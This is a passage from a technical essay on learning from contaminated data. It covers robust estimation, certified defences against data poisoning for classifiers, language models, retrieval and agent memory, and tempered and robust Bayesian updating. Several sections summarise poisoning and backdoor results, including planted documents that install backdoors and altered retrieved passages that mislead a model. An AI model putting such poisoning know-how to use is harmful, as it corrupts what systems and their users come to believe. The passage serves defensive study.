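Removing the most extreme points doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each document has 10,000 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A clean document then typically lies at a distance of about 100 from the average. If an attacker places 1% of the documents at that distance, all in the same direction, none of them looks unusually far away, but together they move the average by 1.

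In 2016, two groups (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart; and Lai, Rao and Vempala) found efficient methods that work in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the main idea as detecting a "conspiracy" of outliers. Bad points in random directions mostly cancel out, so only those that lie in the same direction matter, and these increase the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction rises from 1 to about 100.

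A filtering algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is close to what good data should have, the algorithm returns the average. Otherwise, it removes the points that are extreme in that direction, or gives them less weight, and repeats. It loses some good points, but more bad ones. For data that follow a bell curve, the final error is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, however many numbers each data point contains.

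That error never reaches zero. Chen and colleagues show that the best possible squared error in estimating an average from bell-curve data is, up to a constant factor, the larger of $d/n$ and $\varepsilon^2$. Only the first term shrinks as records accumulate. With a single number to estimate and 1% contamination, collecting more than roughly 10,000 records helps little.

Filtering looks for errors that point the same way, so it suits systematic bias better than most methods. But it relies on knowing how much honest data vary. Text has no standard amount of variation, and honest documents also form clusters. Pages in Latvian or papers from a small scientific field would stand out in some direction just as a campaign would. An algorithm that removed unusual clusters might delete the only accurate reports on a subject, such as those from the three independent laboratories whose findings most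 papers on β amyloid ignored.

### Several answers when most of the data are bad

When at least half of the data is bad, no single estimate is guaranteed to be accurate, because the bad records can look like a different but complete set of good ones. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) avoids this limit by using list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

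Suppose a quarter of the websites about a town are honest, and the rest belong to three rival campaigns, each with its own consistent history. An algorithm can produce a list of about four histories that includes the honest one, but it can't identify which one that is. Dishonest websites that don't resemble the honest ones form separate clusters, and those that do resemble them can't shift the honest candidate far. The list stays short because a campaign needs a substantial share of the data to create a convincing candidate. The list's length therefore depends on the honest share, not on the number of websites.

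The learner can then use a small set of trusted records to choose from the list, a setup Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model. The number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each trusted record ruled out half of the remaining candidates, two would be enough for a list of four and ten for a list of about a thousand. The trusted set can be small because the untrusted data have already narrowed an unlimited range of possible answers to a few.

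The estimates can be inaccurate when little of the data is honest. For the average of a set of points, Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound that grows roughly as one over the square root of the honest share, so with 1% honest data the bound is about ten times the spread of the honest points. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that inaccurate lists also limited earlier semi-verified methods, since a handful of trusted records is enough to pick the best candidate but not to improve it much.

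Trusted records must also bear on the question in dispute. The theory requires them to come from the same distribution as the honest data. If two histories of the town agree about its churches but disagree about its bridge, an archive of church records won't help to choose between them.

A list of candidate theories may be useful even without trusted records if the guardrail blocks an action whenever any credible theory predicts too much harm. A few false reports can eliminate the true theory when theories are weighted by likelihood, whereas a list-decodable algorithm is designed to keep an accurate candidate even when most records are false. The drawback is again excessive caution, because each campaign that gets a candidate onto the list could use it to block harmless actions.

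### Votes over partitions of the data

Another family of defences gives guarantees about individual answers without assuming anything about the distribution of honest data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. A bad record can influence only the model whose part contains it. The guarantee holds even if one bad record gives an attacker full control of that model's vote.

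Suppose 100 models vote on when the bridge opened, and 1931 beats 1932 by 70 votes to 30. Switching one vote narrows the gap by two. An attacker who adds or removes 19 records can at most reduce the result to 51 against 49, so the answer stays the same. In general, if the top two answers have $V_1$ and $V_2$ votes, the answer is certain to survive any $k$ changes for which

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

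This answer is certified against up to 19 changes to the training data. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not work without the poisoned data.

A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record's own content, so an attacker can't move honest records to different parts by adding new ones. The formula also sends a thousand exact copies of a page to the same part, where they can sway only one vote, but a thousand reworded versions could reach every part.

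Levine and Feizi tested the method on image recognition. On a set of handwritten digits, the answer for at least half of the test images was guaranteed not to change even if more than 500 training images were added. On a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee covered only nine added images. Models trained on small parts of the data disagree more on harder tasks, which narrows the gaps between the votes.

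Later work has improved the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping parts and certifies up to about 5% more of the test images at the same accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one bad record controls a model's vote. For very wide networks, it calculates exactly whether a given number of false labels could change an answer. When the individual models are robust, a few large parts can give stronger guarantees than many small ones and take much less computation to train.

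### Certificates for language models

Generated text is harder to certify than an image label, because an attacker who changes the first token also changes the context for every later token. The number of possible replies is also enormous, and many differences between them are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. Stability means that a limited attack cannot change any token. Validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

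The first test of validity used AI agents that choose which software tool to use. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts of 100, and a separate copy of a model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on each part. The 500 copies then voted on the tool call. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the agents choose another valid tool call. This is almost the highest minimum that 500 votes can guarantee.

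The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. A certificate guarantees that an answer withstands poisoning, but even a wrong answer can have a high certificate. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

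Guarantees for open-ended replies are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences between answers. With one poisoned example, the first token of the reply was guaranteed to stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine, this fell to between 10% and 46% under a simple vote, or between 42% and 62% with a run-off between the leading tokens. Even with one poisoned example, the guaranteed part of the reply averaged only about six tokens under the simple vote.

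The method did better against a real attack than these worst-case figures suggest. The researchers manipulated 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover, to make the models mention particular people, companies or topics. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model, but in fewer than 6% against the group.

These guarantees cover only fine-tuning and preference data. All the models in a group start from the same pretrained model, so a falsehood in its original corpus could influence every vote. Extending the method to pretraining would leave each model with little data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents installed a backdoor at every model size they tested. A certificate against that many documents requires at least 501 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for their largest model among 501 models would leave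 each with about 520 million, which is very little for learning either language or facts.

### Global and local contamination

A contamination model with one rate for the whole corpus fits text poorly because bad records are not spread evenly across questions. Let $w_q$ be the share of the corpus that concerns question $q$, and $\varepsilon_q$ the contamination rate among those records. The global rate is the weighted average

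$$\varepsilon = \sum_q w_q\,\varepsilon_q$$

A limit on the global rate constrains the local rate only for questions that take up a larger share of the corpus than $\varepsilon$. If the global limit is 0.1%, every record on a question could be false if that question makes up less than 0.1% of the corpus, as almost all questions do. Suppose a corpus of a billion records contains one correct record about the bridge and the fourteen that go back to the clerk's mistake. Those fourteen errors add only 0.0000014% to the global rate, but the local rate is 93%.

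Robust estimators can meet their guarantees and still get such a question wrong. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, an estimate of a single average from a billion records could include around 30,000 bad ones with little loss of accuracy. But an answer about the bridge depends on only fifteen records. Data voids are the questions on which a few planted records produce a high local rate of contamination.

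Voting over partitions has the same problem. If only fifteen records mention the bridge, at most fifteen of the 500 models are trained on any data about it. The other 485 must extrapolate from data about bridges in general, and a large gap in their votes would reflect that shared extrapolation. The certificate would be valid, but the answer it protects would be based on almost no evidence about this bridge.

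A high local rate of contamination directly affects systems that search for documents before answering, because they select the few passages that best match the question. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered some of the passages retrieved for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scoring counted the model as fooled in 36% of cases with one altered passage, 54% with two and 72% with three. It also counted the model as fooled in 0.4% of cases with no altered passages, although the model had adopted no false information in those cases. Accurate documents elsewhere in the collection did not change the passages the model was given.

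Some defences apply the contamination assumption to the retrieved passages instead of the whole collection. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every combination of a given number of passages and looks for a tight cluster containing more than half of these combinations. Its guarantee requires most combinations to be free of poisoned text. Eight passages, for example, form 28 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 15 pairs are clean, just over half, but if three are poisoned, only 10 are. On one set of search questions with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly.

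*SMSR* (2026) uses a similar vote to protect the stored memories of AI agents. The agent answers several times from random samples of its retrieved memories and takes the majority answer. If one of 20 retrieved entries is poisoned and the agent takes five votes, each from a sample of five entries, the chance of a malicious majority is at most 10.4%. With two poisoned entries, the same formula gives 40%. These limits do depend on the right quantity, the share of bad records among those that determine the answer. But an attacker who writes for one question can expect several planted texts to be retrieved together.

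A limit on the number of planted records is often easier to justify than a limit on their share, because writing and placing text takes some effort. If honest sources are right 80% of the time, their correct statements outnumber their wrong ones by 60% of the honest total, so a campaign of 250 false statements can overturn the majority on any question with fewer than about 417 honest statements. Questions with more honest statements would be safe from a campaign of that size, as long as the honest sources' mistakes were independent. Very few questions have enough honest coverage to protect the majority against a publisher as prolific as the Pravda network.

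## Posteriors that give the data less weight

A learner that cannot bound how many of its records are bad can still give all of them less weight. Several modified versions of Bayes' rule do this without changing the learner's theories. They can be tested on the corpus with 550 assertions and 450 denials of a false claim, where ordinary Bayes finds 138.6 nats of evidence for the claim, which gives odds of 10<sup>60</sup> to 1. The modified rules can make the learner far less confident, but under most of them the evidence still favors the false claim.

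### Tempering

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner keeps its prior. Tempering multiplies the log of every likelihood ratio by $\eta$, so $\eta = 0.01$ reduces 138.6 nats of evidence to 1.386, or odds of 4 to 1.

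Raising the likelihood to a positive power cannot turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it, so a learner that starts with even odds will favour the false claim whatever the value of $\eta$. A good prior now helps more, because the data no longer overwhelm it. If the learner starts at 1,000 to 1 against the claim, it ends at 250 to 1 against.

Unbiased evidence loses just as much weight as biased evidence. Suppose ten independent sources comment on an obscure question and eight of them are right. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives odds of 4,096 to 1 for the truth, but setting $\eta = 0.01$ reduces them to 1.09 to 1.

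### Choosing the power from the data

Grünwald and van Ommen, whose learner fitted a wildly bending curve to points scattered around a flat line, proposed an algorithm called SafeBayes to choose $\eta$. It tries a series of powers from 1 down to a small fraction. For each power it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the records so far, and measures how badly a theory drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next record. It then picks the power with the lowest total:

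$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P_\eta(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\big[-\log P(x_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

An ordinary Bayesian score would instead average the theories' predictions before taking the logarithm. A blend of bad curves can then score well if it happens to predict well, and Grünwald and van Ommen found that using this score tends to give a power too close to 1 to fix the problem.

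Their main experiment used the same mixture of exact zeros and noisy points as the curve example, but the outcome depended on 4 of 50 possible predictors. Over 30 runs, ordinary Bayes chose the wrong number of predictors, predicted poorly and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data when there were 100 possible predictors. SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did without the zeros, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. When the learner's assumptions were correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

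SafeBayes would not help with the 1,000 statements. A typical statement has a log loss of 0.85 nats under the theory that the claim is true and 0.99 under the theory that it is false. The total loss is therefore lowest, on average, at $\eta = 1$, the power that moves the posterior to the first theory fastest. In this corpus the ordinary posterior quickly concentrates on the wrong theory, and Grünwald and van Ommen explain that their algorithm chooses a power well below 1 only if that posterior fails to concentrate.

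Other methods of choosing the power have a similar limitation. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several that aim to make the learner's stated uncertainty match how much its answer would vary if the data were collected again. If the new data had the same slant, the answer would vary little and be wrong every time. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) points out that in large samples, a fixed power changes the width of the posterior but not its centre. It also compares five ways of choosing the power in a regression that left out an important predictor. As the sample size $n$ grew, the power chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant, while the power chosen by a Bayesian form of cross-validation shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

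Research on neural networks often finds that giving the data more weight improves predictions. In the "cold posterior effect", some Bayesian networks predict better with a power above 1. *Priors Matter* (2025) found this effect in networks that learn to play simple video games. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that it is a sign of underfitting, while other researchers attribute it to badly chosen priors or inaccurate approximations to the posterior. Whatever the cause, a developer who tuned the power for predictive accuracy might give a slanted corpus extra weight. A power of 2 would double the evidence for the false claim to 277 nats.

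At the other extreme, *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) builds a posterior for neural networks from the average loss per record instead of the total. For classification, this amounts to $\eta = 1/n$, so the whole data set has the weight of a single record. The 1,000 statements would then give odds of 1.15 to 1.

### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power of this kind from an assumption about the data. They suppose that an unseen clean data set $X$ follows one of the learner's theories and that the observed data $x$ are a slightly corrupted version of it. The learner should then condition on the clean data being close to the observed data, not identical to them:

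$$P\big(\theta \;\big|\; D(\hat p_x \,\|\, \hat p_X) < R\big)$$

Here $\hat p_x$ and $\hat p_X$ are the frequencies in the two data sets and $D$ is the KL divergence between them. The learner doesn't know the size of the corruption, so it gives the allowed distance $R$ an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the guardrail's threshold.) The result is approximately a tempered posterior with

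$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}, \qquad n\eta = \frac{\alpha n}{\alpha+n} < \alpha$$

The data never count for more than $\alpha$ records, and the share of its weight that a sample keeps falls from nearly all to almost none as the sample grows.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a laboratory testing whether an outcome occurs exactly half the time. The learner starts with equal odds on that hypothesis and on an unknown rate. If corruption might shift the observed rate by about two percentage points, they recommend $\alpha = 1/(2 \times 0.02^2) = 1{,}250$. Suppose 100,000 trials produce the outcome 51% of the time. Ordinary Bayes gives the 50% hypothesis a probability of about one in two million, but their formula gives it about 96%. If the observed rate is 56% instead, their formula gives the hypothesis 0.4%, so the learner can still detect departures much larger than the expected corruption.

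The table applies both methods to corpora in which 55% of statements assert the false claim.

| Statements | Odds under ordinary Bayes | Odds with η = 0.01 | Odds with α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 million | 1.15 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>60</sup> | 4 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>602</sup> | 1.0 million | 910,000 |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>6,021</sup> | 10<sup>60</sup> | 1.03 million |

Tempering with a fixed power only delays certainty. Coarsening limits the odds to about a million to 1, because it caps the total weight of the evidence at that of 100 records, which is 13.9 nats here. After 1,000 statements, the learner has received 12.6 of those nats.

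A learner that expected this much corruption would choose a much smaller $\alpha$. The false theory's rival says that the claim is false and sources are right 80% of the time, and it diverges from the corpus by 0.297 nats. Setting the mean allowed distance to that value gives $\alpha \approx 3.4$, and the 1,000 statements then leave odds of only 1.6 to 1. But an honest corpus, with 800 correct statements out of 1,000, would give odds of only 16 to 1 for the truth. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is that the learner remains more uncertain than it needs to be when there is less corruption than expected. They also say that anyone who can easily model the corrupting process should include it in the theories instead.

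It's also unclear what $n$ should count in a text corpus. If $n$ counts every record in a corpus of a billion, then with $\alpha = 100$ each record has a ten-millionth of its ordinary weight, and the learner learns almost nothing about any one question. If $n$ counts only the records on one question, the method does little to protect a data void, because ten planted pages would still count as about nine.

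A limit on total evidence works better in a guardrail that acts on its most pessimistic credible theory. In the pipe example, five clean reports from the contractor eliminated the theory that the pipe was corroded. If all inspection reports together could count as at most four reports, the odds against corrosion could never pass 1,584 to 1. The theory would stay in the set however many reports the contractor filed, but honest inspectors could never rule out corrosion either. The proof of Proposition 4.5 also holds when likelihoods are raised to a fixed power of at most 1, because the average likelihood ratio under the true theory remains at most 1.

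### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, go further and replace the likelihood with any loss function, $\ell(\theta, x)$, that measures how badly $\theta$ fits a record:

$$P_\ell(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-w\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i)\Big)$$

If the loss is the negative log likelihood and $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. Other losses let a learner estimate a quantity such as a median without modeling the whole process that produced the data.

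The weight $w$ matters because a loss has no natural scale. Suppose a theory loses one point for every statement that contradicts it. The theory that the claim is true loses 450 points and the theory that it is false loses 550, so the odds for the claim are $e^{100w}$. They are about 10<sup>43</sup> with $w = 1$ and 2.7 with $w = 0.01$. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that these odds represent beliefs only if the loss is log loss. With other losses, the formula is a coherent way of choosing decisions at random. A guardrail that needs the probability of harm therefore cannot take it directly from a posterior based on another loss.

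One use of generalised Bayes is to discount surprising records. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single record that a theory considers nearly impossible can eliminate the theory. The β-divergence leads to a loss with a limit:

$$\ell_\beta(\theta,x) = -\frac{\beta+1}{\beta}\,P(x\mid\theta)^{\beta} + \int P(y\mid\theta)^{1+\beta}\,dy, \qquad \beta > 0$$

When $P(x \mid \theta)$ is close to zero, the first term almost vanishes and the record hardly affects the comparison. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the β-posterior approaches the ordinary posterior. One of the eleven surveyors typed 20,000 metres instead of 200. If measurements normally vary by about a metre and the prior is flat, the ordinary posterior centres on 2,000 metres, while the β-posterior stays at 200.

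Now suppose that four surveyors correctly report 200 metres and six guidebooks give 210, which they all copied from one mistaken atlas. The ordinary posterior centres on 206. With $\beta = 0.5$, the posterior has one peak at 200 and another, 44 times as high, at 210. The method treats the correct records as outliers. This is expected, because a β-posterior continues to describe the majority of the observations when there are outliers (*On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, 2023). The true value remains as a second peak, but with ten times as many records of each kind that peak would be negligible.

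The γ-divergence compares theories through an average over all the records:

$$P_\gamma(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\exp\!\left\{\frac{n}{\gamma}\log\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{P(x_i\mid\theta)}{\|P_\theta\|_{\gamma+1}}\right)^{\!\gamma}\right]\right\}$$

The denominator, $\|P_\theta\|_{\gamma+1} = \big(\int P(y \mid \theta)^{1+\gamma}\,dy\big)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$, adjusts for how spread out the theory's predictions are. *Robust Bayesian Regression with Synthetic Posterior* (2019) notes that this posterior ignores outliers if they are well separated from the other data. Someone planting a false figure could keep it from being ignored by choosing a plausible one.

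On the 1,000 statements, the β-divergence with $\beta = 1$ and $w = 1$ and the γ-divergence with $\gamma = 1$ each leave 120 nats of evidence for the false claim. Neither has much to discount, because both theories give every statement a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. No single assertion or denial is therefore an outlier, and the corpus is surprising only as a whole.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) judges the posterior by how well the average of its theories predicts. When no single theory is correct, the posterior approaches the mixture that predicts best instead of settling on one theory. For a corpus with 55% assertions, that mixture puts 58% of its weight on the theory that the claim is true, which predicts 80% assertions, and 42% on the theory that it is false, which predicts 20%, because 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 is about 0.55.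 These weights are much more modest than odds of 10<sup>60</sup> to 1, and the method doesn't require anyone to choose a power. But the weights describe the mixture of statements in the corpus, so if 80% of the statements asserted a false claim, all the weight would shift to the theory that the claim is true.

### Sets of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger and others developed from the 1980s, repeats the calculation with many priors and reports the range of answers. A common choice is the ε-contamination class, which applies the mixture in Huber's model to the prior:

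$$\Gamma = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\,q \;:\; q \text{ any prior}\}$$

The learner has a base prior $\pi_0$ but allows that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it could be anywhere. Let $L(\theta)$ be the likelihood of $\theta$, $m$ the average likelihood under $\pi_0$, and $m(A)$ the part of that average that comes from theories in which claim $A$ is true. The lowest and highest posterior probabilities of $A$ are

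$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m(A)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon\sup_{\theta\notin A}L(\theta)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m(A)+\varepsilon\sup_{\theta\in A}L(\theta)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon\sup_{\theta\in A}L(\theta)}$$

In the original bridge example, one newspaper raised the probability of 1932 from 0.2 to 0.69. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 0.69 becomes a range from 0.66 to 0.78.

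For the 1,000 statements, the range depends on which theories $q$ may include. If $q$ can only divide its probability between the learner's two original theories, even the lowest posterior for the false claim is within 10<sup>−59</sup> of 1. Varying the prior doesn't help if every theory makes the same mistake about the sources. If $q$ may include theories in which 55% of statements assert the claim whether it is true or false, the range runs from about 10<sup>−68</sup> to almost exactly 1. That range accurately reflects what the statements establish without further assumptions about the sources, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to believe the claim.

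The learner can also vary the likelihood. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes credal Bayesian deep learning, which applies Bayes' rule to every combination of prior and likelihood from a set of each. The choice of likelihoods limits how informative the resulting range of posteriors can be.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use ranges of probabilities to decide when a language model should commit to a single answer. They fine-tune several small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on resamples of the same data, with different settings. An answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any adapter gives it. The model commits to an answer only if that answer's range lies entirely above every other answer's. Otherwise it lists the answers it cannot rule out.

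The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. Corrupting the text that accompanied a question reduced the commitment rate from 87–92% to 65–71%. These results are useful evidence about misleading documents in a prompt. A falsehood in the training data is a harder case, because the adapters share a pretrained model and their fine-tuning data. They could all give the false answer a high probability, so the range of probabilities across adapters would be narrow.

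### Bayesian brittleness

A learner could go further and compute the range of posterior estimates across every model close to its own. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that this range can cover every value the original prior allowed. Their first theorem concerns models of continuous quantities, such as lengths, and measures closeness by total variation distance or a related measure. The result holds however small the allowed distance and however many data points there are, provided the measurements are precise enough.

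One of their examples uses a single observation close to 0.5 to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The original model gives an estimate of 0.5. The altered model differs only in a very narrow interval around the observed value, where the density is a billion times lower unless the parameter $\theta$ is at least 0.999. The interval is so narrow that the two models are almost identical by total variation distance. But the altered model makes the observation nearly impossible for most values of $\theta$, so the estimate jumps to almost 1. A similar change would make it almost 0.

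The second theorem gives the same result when a learner specifies only finitely many features of its prior, such as the distribution of an unknown quantity's average and variance. By contrast, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) note in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that Bayesian inference is robust when the priors in a set differ in only a finite number of ways.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but deny its practical relevance, because the extreme models have gaps exactly where the data fall. Nobody could write down such models before seeing the data or would believe them afterwards. In their example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 lead to an estimate of 0.26. An altered model can raise this to 0.99, but only by relying on a value of $\theta$ under which four observations of 0.40 or less had a probability of about 10<sup>−38</sup>.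 Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, similarly criticizes a later paper by Owhadi and Scovel, arguing that real measurements have limited precision and finitely many possible values, and that too large a set of priors automatically produces brittleness.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior depends on the data in any sensitivity analysis, so objecting to that dependence would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis. In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, Owhadi and Scovel (2013) add that the problem does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

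They also have an example without such extreme gaps. Each model may give each data point a probability that differs from a reference value by at most a factor of $t$ in either direction. Before seeing any data, the highest estimate of a certain probability is 1/2. After $n$ data points it is

$$\frac{1}{1+t^{-2n}}$$

With a tolerance of 1% ($t = 1.01$), the highest estimate is 0.88 after 100 data points and within three billionths of 1 after 1,000. Wallstrom and Higdon's objection has less force here, because systematic bias produces small errors that all point the same way.

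Whether brittleness affects a text corpus depends on how the learner represents the text. Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. If the learner records only whether a statement asserts or denies a claim, changing the assumed reliability from 80% to 79% reduces the evidence in the 1,000 statements only slightly, from 138.6 to 132.5 nats, although the answer is still wrong. A learner that models the exact wording of documents is closer to the continuous case, because the number of possible wordings is enormous and almost every one has a tiny probability.

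A forger may also tailor planted text to the model. Suppose a learner's theories underestimate by a factor of a billion how often a certain phrase occurs in false articles. Random text might never expose the error, but a forger who found it could shift the odds a billionfold with one article.

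## Estimating how reliable each source is

Tempering and related methods discount accurate records as heavily as false ones. A learner can instead estimate how reliable each source is and weight that source's statements accordingly. But it usually has to infer a source's reliability and the truth of its statements from each other, so a mistake about either can reinforce itself.

### One witness

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed a single witness of unknown reliability in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out their model and compare it with a later one. A reliable witness always tells the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with probability $a$ whether it is true or false. Let $h$ be the claim's probability before the report and $r$ the probability that the witness is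 reliable. When the witness asserts the claim, Bayes' rule updates both:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,(r+(1-r)a)}{hr+(1-r)a} \qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Trust in the witness rises if $h$ is greater than $a$ and falls if it is smaller. Suppose a stranger has a 50% chance of being reliable, and $a$ is also 0.5. If the stranger asserts something that already had a probability of 80%, the claim's probability rises to 92% and the probability that the stranger is reliable rises to 62%. An implausible report mostly lowers trust in whoever made it. If the claim had a probability of only 1%, its probability rises to 2.9%, but the probability that the stranger is reliable falls to 2%.

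More witnesses can reverse this. Each independent stranger who asserts the claim multiplies its odds by 3. After five such reports, the claim's probability has risen from 1% to 71%, and the probability that a given one of the five strangers is reliable has recovered to 47%.

Agreement on an unlikely claim can even be more convincing than agreement on a likely one. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. For example, suppose a crime has several equally likely suspects. Each witness again has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness names a suspect at random.

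| Suspects | Probability of guilt after one witness | After two witnesses name the same suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 55% | 93% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99% |

Two witnesses guessing at random would rarely pick the same name out of a hundred, so their agreement needs another explanation. The best explanation is that the name is correct, but only if the witnesses are independent. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) treats sources as independent when each learns about a fact only by observing it and is not influenced by other sources' reports or the facts behind those reports. Two newspapers that took a name from the same police leak would not be independent.

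The same paper notes that a known, consistent liar is very informative, because the listener can reverse whatever the liar says. The witness model has no liars, but a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows for them by letting a source's reliability range from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The model keeps a probability distribution over that range.

Researchers usually apply Olsson's model one report at a time, and Merdes and colleagues show that this loses information. After a report, beliefs about the claim and the source depend on each other, but the next update treats them as independent. Suppose a learner gives a claim a probability of 80% and expects the source's reliability to be two-thirds on average, with higher values proportionally more likely. The source asserts the claim once and denies it once. These reports should cancel out however reliable the source is, leaving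 the claim at 80%. Updating one report at a time gives 75.5% if the assertion came first and 73.7% if the denial did. An early assertion fits the learner's belief and raises its trust in the source, so the later denial counts for more. A learner that reads each document once and keeps only a running score for its source would make this mistake.

### Alternating between answers and error rates

When many sources answer the same questions, a learner can compare them with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records, where staff make errors and nobody may know the correct entry. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that combines crowd workers' labels, describes the steps. With a majority vote as the starting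 point, they are:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Use the current answers to estimate each observer's error rates, meaning how often the observer gives answer $k$ when the correct answer is $c$.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If $p_c$ is the overall frequency of answer $c$, and $e_w(k \mid c)$ is the error rate of observer $w$, step 3 is Bayes' rule:

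$$P(\text{answer to } j \text{ is } c \mid \text{responses}) \;\propto\; p_c \prod_w e_w(y_{jw} \mid c)$$

Here $y_{jw}$ is what observer $w$ said about question $j$. Separate rates for each kind of error are useful because a doctor may often miss a disease but almost never diagnose one that isn't there. The algorithm then gives that doctor's positive diagnoses a lot of weight and the negative ones little. But multiplying the rates assumes that observers make their errors independently.

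Truth discovery applies the same idea to websites that disagree about facts. In 2008, Yin, Han and Yu introduced TruthFinder, which scores each website by the average probability of the facts it states, and each fact by the scores of the websites that state it. It treats a fact as true if at least one of these websites is right. A fact stated by three websites that are each right 80% of the time therefore gets a probability of 99.2%, even if thirty other websites contradict it. TruthFinder reduces this overconfidence with a fixed "dampening factor".

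### Copies that share mistakes

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, replaced the fixed factor with an estimate of which sources had copied from which. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true statements. Accurate sources agree without copying, but there are usually many ways to be wrong, so independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake.

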